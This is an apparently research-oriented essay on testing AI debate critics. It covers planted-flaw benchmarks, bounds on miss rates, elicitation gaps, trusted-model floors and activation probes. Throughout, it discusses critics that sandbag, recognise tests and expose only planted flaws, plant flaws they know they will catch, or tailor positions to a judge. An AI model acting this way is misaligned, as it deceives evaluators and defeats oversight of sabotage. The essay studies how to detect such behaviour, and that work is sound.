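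Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that all measures, manipulations and exclusions were reported, and no system's review raised the possibility that some were not. The social-science agent's undisclosed subgroup comparisons are the same kind of omission. Litvak's reviewers saw only the paper, whereas a debate critic could also open the agent's files.

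A critic won't necessarily use the sources it can access. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers cited in the astrophysics articles but never did, and it found only 27% of the citation errors even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, which always retrieves cited papers, found 47%. Testers should therefore record which files the critic opened as well as what it wrote.

Redwood Research's *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes a test on sabotaged versions of nine machine-learning codebases. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would give a sabotaged codebase a higher suspicion score than a clean one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first suggested fix was right in 42% of cases. People working with AI help did slightly worse. This result is not reassuring, and it is the closest of the results here to the threat that the safety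 case is about.

The mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted are mostly local slips, and GPT-5.5 found 91% of them in the machine-learning papers. Checking whole proofs seems harder. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that frontier models miss critical errors when they verify advanced proofs. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests checkers on natural errors that people labelled in frontier models' proofs. One specialised checker scored 78.3 on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. That checker is now old, but the drop shows how misleading a score on easier material can be.

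These benchmarks provide evidence about the first two scores and about false alarms. None of them measures whether a critic can persuade a judge in a debate, so a developer still has to run the debates.

### How many flaws to plant

If the critic misses a share p of the flaws, the probability that it misses none of n independent flaws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, so

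p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the critic catches all 300 planted flaws, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 flaws with no misses, and each miss raises the number of flaws required.

| Misses | Flaws needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Flaws needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
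| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 buggy modules, but this result alone shows only that its miss rate on such bugs is probably below 2.6%.

The flaws also have to be independent. Ten debates about each of 30 flaws don't count as 300 trials, because a critic that misses a flaw once will often miss it again. Results for different flaws in the same paper can also be correlated. If testers plant ten flaws in each of 30 papers and the correlation within a paper is 0.2, the 300 flaws provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 2.8%, even if the critic catches every flaw.

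Because honesty has to be the better strategy on every class of question, testers need a separate bound for each class. With ten classes and 95% confidence in each bound, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, testers need to plant about 530 flaws per class, or 5,300 in total, and the critic has to catch them all.

A developer may not need such a low miss rate. In the earlier example with 200 actions per run, the required catch rate was 60% in every class. If the critic's true catch rate is 70%, testers need about 150 flaws in a class to have an 80% chance of showing that it meets the requirement. That number is manageable, though verifying 150 flawed research papers in every class would still be a lot of work.

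Planting more flaws can't fix a biased selection. The bound applies only to flaws that come from the same planting process, in the same proportions. Litvak's reviewers might have looked nearly perfect if he had planted only insertions that they tended to catch, and planting more of them would not have revealed the reviewers' weakness on omissions.

A proposer can beat the bound even if it uses the same kinds of flaw as the planters. Suppose the critic always misses 1% of the flaws and always catches the rest. If the proposer can try 100 flaws and keep one that works, the probability that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The critic's catch rate therefore falls from 99% on planted flaws to 37% when the proposer chooses the flaw. In practice the proposer might need far more attempts, but it gets them during training.

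### Who should plant the flaws

| Planter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | No shared blind spots or motives with the critic | Slow, and their flaws may differ from a model's |
| A weaker model | Many flaws at low cost | May not think of flaws that a strong critic would miss |
| A model as capable as the critic | Can plant flaws as subtle as the proposer's | May be unwilling to expose the critic |
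| A proposer rewarded for hiding flaws | Searches for what this critic misses | Requires a training run and a reliable answer key |

Xi and colleagues compare planting models most directly. Errors inserted by GPT 5 were harder to find than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's model, which planted none of them, found 28% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. But we can't tell whether GPT 5 was better at planting or at discarding easy errors, because only 5% of its errors survived the filters and other checks, compared with 32% of Gemini's. Human checkers judged 97% of a sample of GPT 5's errors to be real, compared with 90% for Gemini, so a more capable planter may also produce a more accurate answer key.

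In the final test, GPT 5 found 31% of its own errors that had survived filtering, even though a copy of it had missed each of them during filtering. More lenient scoring in the final test probably explains some of this. Still, one failed attempt doesn't show that a critic can't find a flaw, so testers who want hard flaws should check each candidate several times.

Using the same model to plant flaws and to act as critic is risky if the model may be withholding what it can do. It could plant flaws that it would be sure to mention as critic, and so pass the test. At least some of the flaws should therefore come from people or from other developers' models.

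None of these benchmarks used a model trained to plant flaws that a critic would miss. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs. Exploiter runs against a frozen critic would produce flaws of this kind, so testers can save the false answers that win and use them to test later versions of the critic.

Testers can use fewer resources by having an ordinary planter write 1, 10 or 100 candidate flaws for each answer. They keep the flaw that the critic misses most often in trial debates, then measure the catch rate in new debates. If the critic catches 95% of flaws with one candidate, 80% with 10 and 50% with 100, the developer can expect it to do even worse against a proposer with millions of attempts.

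### Whether planted flaws are too easy

The main objection to these tests is that planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a capable proposer would choose. Mahmud tested part of this objection by comparing real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. The real bugs were mistakes by code-writing models, and each planted bug changed a single operator. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). A developer who tested only on the planted bugs would have underestimated the miss rate on real bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a real bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right.

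Better planting methods can make planted flaws more like real ones. The bugs in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) were made by learning how programmers fixed real bugs and reversing those changes. People found them more realistic than bugs a model had simply edited in, and models had more trouble fixing them than the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience tried to tell generated bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found no evidence that experts could reliably tell the two apart.

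But realistic flaws aren't necessarily hard to find, and the real bugs in all these comparisons were accidents, written by a system that wasn't trying to get them past a reviewer. Some of the flawed proofs in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) show what a harder case might look like. They presented false mathematics from unfamiliar areas in a rigorous form, and standard AI graders accepted them. A checker that had to justify every step separately rejected all the invalid proofs and failed to verify only three of the valid ones, so a better procedure can help, though the set of proofs was small and hand-picked.

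The objection is therefore mostly right, and it makes a failed test more informative than a passed one. If the critic misses 40% of fairly obvious planted flaws, it is very unlikely to do better against a proposer that has learned what it overlooks. If it catches 99%, it can handle flaws of that kind, but the developer still needs exploiter runs to find out which flaws a proposer trained to exploit the critic could get past it. A catch rate from planted flaws is best treated as an upper estimate of d. Obfuscated arguments are a separate problem because it may be that no critic can find their flaws, so testers can't fairly count them as misses.

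### A critic that recognises the test

A critic might also behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 95% of planted flaws as tests and exposes all of those, but says nothing about any other flaw. Testers would measure a catch rate of 95%, while the catch rate on real sabotage would be zero. Planting more flaws of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without revealing this gap.

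A critic could recognise a test in several ways. Half the answers in a test may be flawed, compared with perhaps one in a hundred in deployment. A planted sentence may not match the style around it. If the answer comes from a well-known paper, the critic may have memorised the original during training, which is why Zubeldia and colleagues used only papers published after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

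In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. Two of the models, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell evaluations from deployment when asked. But the team built a simulation of internal deployment, and none of the models could reliably tell its transcripts from real deployment transcripts. So testers can make a test hard to recognise, at least for those models. The study didn't involve debate critics, and newer models may be harder to fool.

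Developers can test whether planted flaws are recognizable by training a classifier, starting from the same model as the critic, to tell them from natural ones. Both sets of answers have to be flawed, or the classifier could succeed just by finding the flaws. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, and found that small models struggled but larger ones did steadily better. Because those classifiers could have succeeded by finding the inserted bugs, the result doesn't show whether the bugs looked artificial. If a classifier can tell planted flaws from natural ones, the critic may be able to as well. If it can't, that is some reassurance, though the critic might notice cues that the classifier didn't learn.

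Testers can mix flawed papers in with real ones during live work, so that the critic sees the usual mix of topics and low rate of errors. If a company debates 2,000 papers a month and plants a flaw in 1% of them, testing 300 flaws takes 15 months. At 5% it takes three months, but the planted flaws are less rare and the tests take up more staff time. Someone also has to make sure nobody uses the flawed papers.

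**Mixing in natural errors.** Testers can include errors found in earlier work and compare the critic's catch rates on planted and natural errors of similar type and difficulty. A lower rate on natural errors could mean that they are harder or that the critic recognises the planted ones as tests. Running other developers' models on the same errors helps to show which. If those models show the same difference, difficulty is the likelier explanation, as in Mahmud's experiment, where ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. If only the critic shows it, the developer should suspect that the critic recognises tests.

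When someone discovers an error in a paper that has already been through debate, testers can check whether the critic mentioned it. The debate wasn't set up as a test, so the critic couldn't have recognised it as one. The developer can also pick debated papers at random and have experts audit them thoroughly, which avoids relying on errors that happen to surface. If the experts find 20 errors in 200 papers and the critic had exposed 12 of them, its estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. At a week per paper, the audit would take about four years of expert time, and the estimate would still be too high if the experts tend to miss the same errors as the critic.

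## Comparing the debaters with stronger ways of drawing out ability

If a debate-trained critic exposes 70% of planted flaws, that may be the best its model can do, or the model may be capable of exposing 90% and debate training may have brought out only part of that ability. To find out, testers use the strongest methods they have to improve the same model's performance as a critic, then compare the results with the debate-trained version.

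The elicitation gap is the best score that any method gets from the model minus the debate-trained score, on the same task and before the same judge. If k methods get scores S₁ to Sₖ,

gap = max(S₁, …, Sₖ) − S(debate).

Testers should calculate the gap both in reward, which the equilibrium claim is about, and in the share of real flaws exposed. Exploiters learn only from the judge's verdicts. The methods in this section can also use answer keys, expert critiques and extra tools, so they might bring out ability that training against the judge never would.

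The idea for this comparison comes from general testing of AI capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that, on some tasks requiring a model to act on its own, performance depended much more on how the model's ability was drawn out than on which version of the model was used.

### Why the true gap may be larger

The formula covers only the methods that testers tried. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a model's score can always be improved further, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. It cites researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. Testers who measured the gap without these methods would have greatly underestimated it. A large measured gap is enough to refute the claim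 that a debater is near its best, but a small one supports the claim only if the methods were strong.

Noise can push the measured gap in the other direction. For example, five methods might all have a true catch rate of 70%, the same as the debate-trained critic. If testers measure each on 300 flaws and the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 3 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best method on one set of flaws and measuring the gap on another.

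### What each method controls for

| Method | What a higher score suggests | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | Poor instructions or missing tools held the critic back | The debate-trained critic may need the same tools for a fair comparison |
| More reasoning per debate | The critic ran out of time to think | Each debate costs more |
| Best-of-n sampling | The critic sometimes produces winning critiques that it usually doesn't | It can't find a critique that the critic never produces |
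| Supervised fine-tuning on good critiques | Examples bring out a skill that debate training didn't | The examples may teach a new skill |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | Reliable rewards bring out more than the judge's verdicts did | The key may be too small, or the model may resist |

Changing the prompt may have little effect on a critic's behavior after debate training. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained ended up behaving the same way with either of two quite different prompts. Testers should therefore also try new prompts on the model from before debate training. Kenton and colleagues' critics also had no calculator, search or ability to run code. If adding a calculator raised a critic's catch rate by 10 points, the developer could provide one instead of changing the training.

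Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate critiques that someone has judged to be good. Critiques from experts or a stronger model may teach the critic things it couldn't do before. To check for this, testers can leave some kinds of flaw out of the examples. If a few dozen critiques about statistical errors also make the critic better at spotting faked data, they have probably drawn out a general skill. If the critic improves only on statistical errors, the critiques may have taught it to find them.

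A failed fine-tuning run isn't strong evidence that the skill is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that the results of full fine-tuning varied widely between runs with very few examples. The paper's method instead intervenes on selected attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. On one model, it did better with four examples than full fine-tuning did with sixteen.

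Reinforcement learning with an answer key is usually the strongest comparison, but it needs many questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer this way on a fifth of their mathematics problems, it improved faster on those problems but did worse on held-out ones than when it was trained on the full set. A small answer key can make the gap between the debaters and this comparison look smaller than it is. A model that withholds its ability can have the same effect, because reinforcement learning may not draw that ability out. The models that Jang and colleagues built to underperform resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore their skills.

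In a single run with the full answer key, the proposer was 2.6 points more accurate than with debate, which suggests that debate training left some of its mathematical ability unused. The answer-key proposer never had to convince the judge, so the difference isn't quite an elicitation gap as defined above. A proposer could solve more problems but get a lower reward because it explains its solutions badly.

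Sharing weights between the proposer and critic may also reduce performance, since Kenton and colleagues warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. A critic trained separately avoids this problem, so it might do better even without an answer key. Testers can isolate the effect of the key by comparing a critic trained on it with an exploiter, which also trains separately but learns from the judge.

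### Missing ability or trouble communicating it

A critic that scores poorly with the judge may be unable to recognise wrong answers, or it may recognise them but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained two critics with the answer key, and comparing them helps separate these explanations. The critic that only had to classify solutions did reasonably well on held-out problems, while the one that had to bring the judge to the right verdict improved slowly. If the first critic had also failed, the most likely explanation would have been that the model lacked the ability. Its success shows that the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and that most of the difficulty was in writing critiques that persuaded the judge.

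The experiment leaves out finding the error, a step between recognising a wrong answer and persuading the judge. A critic can classify a solution as right or wrong by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without finding where the solution went wrong. It would then have little to show a sceptical judge. The game's rules made the task harder still, because the judge ruled on the final answer and not on the reasoning. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a critic that spots such a step may also have to work out the correct answer.

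Subtracting one reward curve from the other doesn't give the gap, because the two measure different things. If the judge is right 80% of the time on its own, a critic rewarded for the judge's verdict earns 0.8 even when it writes nothing useful. A critic rewarded for its own verdict would earn about 0.5 by guessing if half the solutions were wrong. To measure the loss, testers can record the share of wrong answers that the critic privately classifies as wrong, alongside the scores they already record for planted flaws. If the critic classifies 90% as wrong, states the actual error in 80% and wins 60%, it loses 10 percentage points in finding the error and 20 in convincing the judge.

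Kenton and colleagues did not establish whether the judge was too noisy or too unresponsive to critiques, but testers could investigate this with little extra work. If the judge is noisy, its votes on the same debate will vary, and averaging more votes will give the critic a clearer signal. If it is unresponsive, its votes will stay the same whatever the critic writes. Testers can also show the judge critiques that a mathematician wrote using the answer key. If the judge still accepts 35% of the wrong answers, honest critiques probably can't raise the catch rate much above 65%. The developer would then need a better judge, since a critic that exposes 63% of wrong answers would already be close to the practical limit.

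Such losses aren't inevitable. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges who saw the critic's messages were about as accurate as the critic itself in the three pairings where debate helped. The critic's first message produced the whole gain. Adding rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases, so giving an untrained critic more turns is unlikely to reveal much hidden ability. These critics could agree with the proposer, which may have made judges more willing to believe their objections.

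### What best-of-n sampling can find

Best-of-n sampling, which here means keeping the most damaging of n critiques, requires no training. Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters in its main experiment and a smaller Qwen model as the judge. The judge output only a yes or no, and Arcadia used the probability of yes as the proposer's chance of winning.

Testers don't have to draw new samples for every value of n. If they rank a pool of N critiques from least to most damaging, the chance that best-of-n selects the critique with rank r is

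(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 critiques, the most damaging one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The estimates get noisier as n rises because they depend on fewer critiques.

Choosing the best of 10 critiques added almost no accuracy in this experiment, but Arcadia Alignment calls that result inconclusive. Light selection can't have much effect, heavy selection makes the estimates noisy, and many of the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter.

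The effect of selection also varied between questions, which the average does not show. On five of the ten programming problems, selection helped because the strongest critiques included an input on which the program failed. On another problem it hurt, because even the best critiques included no such input and persuaded the judge with vaguer complaints.

Testers should also check the content of successful critiques, as one example shows. The program used a formula for the average length of a random walk, and a weak critique that found no failing case left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The strongest critique used a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a line and ends when it has visited all of them. The critic claimed that the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the proposer's chance fell to zero. The right answer is 5 (one step to reach an end, then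 four on average to reach the other). The critic was right that the formula fails, but the judge accepted an incorrect calculation.

Extra critiques can help by averaging out noise in the judge's score or by giving testers a stronger critique to select. In a follow-up analysis posted beneath the results, averaging had a large effect, while selection had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals. Testers should therefore compare the best of 16 critiques with the average over the same 16. Otherwise they may credit the critic with hidden skill when they have only made the judge's score less noisy.

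### A trusted model as a floor

A critic that withholds can do so in every sample, so Buhl and colleagues propose using a trusted model's best-of-n score as a floor for the critic's score. Suppose an older, trusted model exposes 65% of planted flaws with its best of 16 samples. If the newer, debate-trained critic exposes only 60%, either its training has gone wrong or it is withholding.

Testers should apply the floor to each class of question separately. A critic that exposes 90% of flaws in nine equally common classes and 20% in the tenth averages 83%, well above a floor of 65%. But it falls 45 points below the floor in the tenth class, as we would expect from a model that withholds ability on one topic.

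The floor becomes less useful as the gap in ability between the new model and the trusted one grows. More samples can raise the floor, but it will still leave out flaws that the trusted model never finds. When flaws are planted, testers can count only the critiques that identify them, so that misleading critiques don't inflate the floor.

If the floor meets the safety case's required catch rate, the developer could instead use the trusted model's sampled critiques in deployment. This requires a reliable way to choose among them without an answer key. But where it works, the safety case no longer depends on whether the stronger critic is trying.

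I think the floor is worth measuring because the measurement takes little compute and a failure is hard to explain away. A pass should count as only weak evidence unless the trusted model is nearly as capable as the critic.

### Reading a 15-point gap

Suppose a debate-trained critic exposes 70% of 300 planted flaws. The best of 16 attempts exposes 72%, and a version of the same model fine-tuned on good critiques exposes 85%, so the measured elicitation gap is 15 percentage points.

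The 2-point gain from sampling is too small to distinguish from noise with 300 flaws. But if each attempt had an independent 70% chance of exposing each flaw, the best of 16 would expose nearly all of them, so the critic must be missing the same flaws repeatedly. If the critic had a one in six chance of exposing a flaw on each attempt, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. So the critic probably exposes most of the remaining 28% of flaws in fewer than one attempt in six, provided that the selection picks out successful critiques when they occur.

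The fine-tuned version shows that the model can find many of these flaws. A developer who stopped at best-of-16 would have concluded that the critic was near its best. The result doesn't show why debate training fell short. The judge may not have rewarded the better critiques, training may have stalled, or the model may have withheld them.

Testers also need to run both comparisons on clean answers, because a method that exposes more flaws only by attacking every answer more effectively hasn't revealed a better critic. If the critic talks the judge into rejecting 10% of clean answers in one attempt, choosing the most damaging of 16 independent attempts would raise that to 81%. The honest win rate h would fall from 0.9 to 0.19, and with a catch rate of 0.72 the margin would be negative.

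### Matching compute

Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much computation per debate as a single critique, and fine-tuning uses extra training. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the compute, testers can give the debate-trained critic the same extra resources. The results might look like this:

| Version of the critic | Flaws exposed |
|---|---|
| Debate-trained, one attempt | 70% |
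| Best of 16 attempts | 72% |
| One attempt with 16 times as much reasoning | 78% |
| More debate training, matching the compute for fine-tuning | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on good critiques | 85% |

Extra debate training explains 3 of the 15 points, leaving a gap of 12 points after matching for compute. More of the same training would be a poor way to close that gap, so the developer should probably change the method. The critic also gains 8 points from longer reasoning, which the developer could get immediately by giving the critic more time in deployment.

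The safety case should include both the unmatched and the matched gap. The unmatched gap shows how much better the model can do, while the matched gap shows whether the rival is a feasible alternative under the same limits, which is what the equilibrium claim concerns. If the debate rules allow one short critique, a critic that needs 16 times as much reasoning isn't a permitted alternative. But those limits should reflect the deployment, where the proposer may have worked on its paper for 12 hours.

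Matching computation can also reverse a comparison. Arcadia Alignment gave proposers a reasoning budget as long as the longest debate transcript, without any debate. Debate still produced more accurate answers on programming problems and puzzles, but the extra reasoning worked better on formal proofs. In preliminary tests on programming problems, Elasky and colleagues used a different control, replacing the critic with a second advocate. This didn't close the gap with debate in the pairing where debate had helped, so the critic was contributing more than extra computation.

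### Tasks without an answer key

On open-ended research, testers can still improve prompts, add tools, allow more reasoning and sample many critiques. They can't use an answer key for reinforcement learning, and they may struggle to find good critiques for fine-tuning. In the example above, they might have measured a gap of 2 points and missed the other 13.

Planted flaws can partly replace the answer key for the critic. Testers know which papers they altered, so they can reward a critic for exposing the alterations and then test it on other kinds of flaw and on natural errors. If this training raises the share of natural errors the critic catches from 50% to 70%, debate training had left it performing well below its ability. If the training helps only with planted flaws, the critic may have learned to recognise the planters' habits. This method provides no similar test for the proposer,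 because an example of a wrong answer doesn't show how good an answer the proposer could have written.

Some questions can be answered later. For example, a critic might object that an experiment won't replicate, and the developer can rerun a sample of experiments to find out whether they do. The results could serve as labels for fine-tuning, but there would probably be only a few hundred, and they would cover only claims that experiments can check.

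UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* discusses two approaches that need fewer reliable labels. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, and the aim is for it to outperform the supervisor. Consistency training looks for answers that predict one another well and don't contradict one another. For example, a critic that attributes a result to chance should also predict that the result will disappear in new data. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, this method nearly matched training on human labels.

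Both approaches have serious limits as comparisons for debate. UK AISI notes that consistency methods have often failed to give a useful signal for reward models in weak-to-strong experiments. They succeeded on short problems with obvious variants to compare, whereas a critic of a research paper would have to find out which other claims bear on the disputed one. Nobody knows whether checking any fixed number of related questions is enough. UK AISI also lists as an open question whether the method can train away misalignment that was present from the start. It might not, because a critic that never mentions sabotage in any paper on one topic may be perfectly consistent.

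Developers can roughly estimate how much ability they are missing by running every method on tasks that have an answer key. If sampling finds only 2 points of a 15-point gap on those tasks, a 2-point result on research papers shouldn't reassure anyone. But the ratio may be different for research papers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when there is no objective answer, so debate training might leave even more of the critic's ability unused in those cases.

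## Comparing debate outcomes with direct answers and internal probes

Without any further training, testers can show the trained critic an answer outside a debate and ask whether the answer is wrong. If the critic says the answer is wrong but never mentions the problem in debate, it probably isn't debating as well as it could. Testers can also look for this mismatch with a probe, a small classifier applied to the critic's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes.

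Testers don't have to know whether the answer is right to find a mismatch, so they can make the comparison on open-ended research papers.

### Asking the critic directly

Testers should question the critic privately under the same conditions as the debate, but without a judge, opponent or role. They open a new conversation with the same trained weights and give the critic the same paper, files and reasoning time. They first ask how likely the paper is to contain a serious flaw, then what the flaw is. If the critic had more time to think in private, a mismatch between its private answer and its position in the debate might only show that it ran out of time in the debate.

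A single private reply is noisy. Suppose the critic is unsure about an answer and calls it wrong 60% of the time, both in private and in debate. If the two replies are independent, then in 40% of the cases where the critic privately calls such an answer wrong, it won't object in the debate, even though the setting made no difference. Testers should therefore ask the private question several times, run several debates, and compare the averages.

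As Kenton and colleagues note, standard debate rewards the critic only for arguing that the proposer is wrong. An objection in debate therefore doesn't show what the critic believes. Testers should count a privately flagged flaw as raised only if the critic states the same flaw in the debate. Otherwise, a critic that objects to everything would appear to disclose every flaw it had flagged.

The same method works for the proposer. Testers ask it the research question in a neutral conversation and compare its reply with the answer it defends in debate. If the two differ, the proposer may be defending an answer because the judge is likely to accept it.

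### The gap between judging and critiquing

The idea of measuring this mismatch comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, to judge whether a summary had a flaw, and to write critiques. Because the same model learned all three tasks, any flaw it could detect should also have been available to it when it wrote a critique.

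The team measured three abilities on one scale, using pairs of answers from the model:

- **Generating (G):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminating (D):** the average quality when the model picks the answer it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing (C):** the average quality when the model critiques both answers, people judge how severe the valid criticisms are, and the answer with the milder criticism wins.

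The difference D − C measures how much the model can detect but doesn't express in a useful critique. Suppose single answers average 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the model's private choice raises this to 5.4 (D), and choosing by critique raises it to 5.2 (C). The gap is 0.2, so choosing by critique gives only half the improvement of the model's private choice.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, but a negative gap for addition and reading comprehension. A negative gap is possible because people discard invalid critiques, which lets the model offer criticisms it is unsure about. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. These models date from 2022 and were not trained with reinforcement learning on critiques, so we can infer little about a current critic from the size of the gap.

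The gap can also arise when the model isn't hiding anything. For example, a model might mark a summary down because it recognises the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, even though it hasn't found a mistake in the summary. Similarly, a critic might distrust a research paper because its results look too clean.

Later results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues' separately trained critics show a gap in the same direction, but the models in Mahmud's hardware tests could explain nearly all the bugs they detected. The gap seems to depend heavily on the task, so a developer has to measure it on the kind of work the system will do.

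*RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark for critiques, separates critiques of a model's own answers from critiques of other models' answers. Developers should do the same, because a critic that shares weights with the other debater is reviewing answers it might have given itself, and its private judgement may miss the same flaws as its critiques.

### Measuring beliefs before a debate

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured models' opinions before making them debate. The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model was inconsistent,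 which left 145.

Every pair of models debated these questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. When both sides wrote simultaneously, o3 won more than 70% of its debates. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended positions they believed.

Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judge tended to choose the same side of a question whichever model defended it. In simultaneous debates, an average of about 84% of its verdicts on a question went to the same side. If the judge tends to prefer the side the debaters believe, that side will win more often even if they argue both sides equally well. Repeating the experiment on questions where the judge and the debaters disagree would help separate the two explanations.

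When GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those that contradicted the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. So a clear, relevant critique is no evidence that the critic believes it.

The most relevant finding for testers came from letting the models choose a side. When the team described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, the models often switched to the side that judge would favour. They rarely switched without a description of the judge. A critic might likewise leave out a flaw it has noticed because it expects the judge to prefer a different objection.

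Testing a model's beliefs by repeating and rewording the question is easy to copy, but the researchers who used this test call it relatively weak. It also removed 155 of the 300 questions. Anyone testing a critic should report the inconsistent cases instead of dropping them, because a model that sometimes conceals what it thinks could also give inconsistent answers.

### Two hundred private flags and 150 objections

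Suppose testers question a critic about 1,000 answers. It privately flags 200 as wrong and, in debate, raises the flaw in 150 of them. The other 50 could mean that the critic has ability it isn't using, but there are several innocent explanations. Testers can check for them in turn, and might find the following:

| What the follow-up finds | Answers | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find nothing wrong with the answer | 20 | The private flag was a mistake |
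| The critic can't name a specific flaw in private either | 12 | It made a guess that it can't justify |
| Testers put the private critique into the debate, and the judge still accepts the answer | 10 | It faces a judge it can't persuade |
| The critic states the flaw once testers lift the word limit | 5 | It had too little room |
| The critic names the flaw in private and the judge finds it convincing, but the critic never uses it in debate | 3 | Training left the ability unused, or the critic is withholding it |

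Only the last three cases clearly show a critic playing below its ability. The 10 unpersuasive critiques are a problem for the safety case because the judge accepts wrong answers, but the critic's best move may have been to leave them out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that unpersuasive critiques could be common with AI judges. The 12 guesses might still be useful in prover-estimator debate, where the critic only has to state a probability for each subclaim.

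The topics of the remaining cases also matter. Three cases on unrelated subjects probably reflect uneven training, but if all three concern papers about monitoring the company's own models, the developer should investigate before deployment.

Debate training can change the critic's private answers. Rewarding a model for objecting may make it more likely to object in private too, which would inflate the 200. Testers should therefore also question a checkpoint from before debate training and track how often each version flags answers known to be correct.

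### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers. To train a probe, testers run the model on texts with known labels and record the list x at one layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The model itself doesn't change.

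Truth probes are trained on statements labeled as true or false, and deception probes on replies labeled by whether the model was lying when it wrote them. Testers could apply a truth probe while the critic reads the proposer's answer, and a deception probe while the critic writes that it has found no problem.

Testers then try the probe on new texts, usually measuring its AUROC. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks almost everything backwards. To use the probe, they also have to choose a threshold, such as one that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

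Research papers often come without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without any. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and fitted the probe's probabilities for them, p⁺ and p⁻, to minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The probe is trained to minimize a penalty with two terms, based on the probabilities it assigns to two opposite answers. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrong answers into the prompt, which lowered the accuracy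 of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

Features other than truth can satisfy these conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method implicitly assumes the feature it finds is the model's knowledge. In a critic, the feature might instead be the answer the judge expects.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models they had trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, the models learned to treat a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high.

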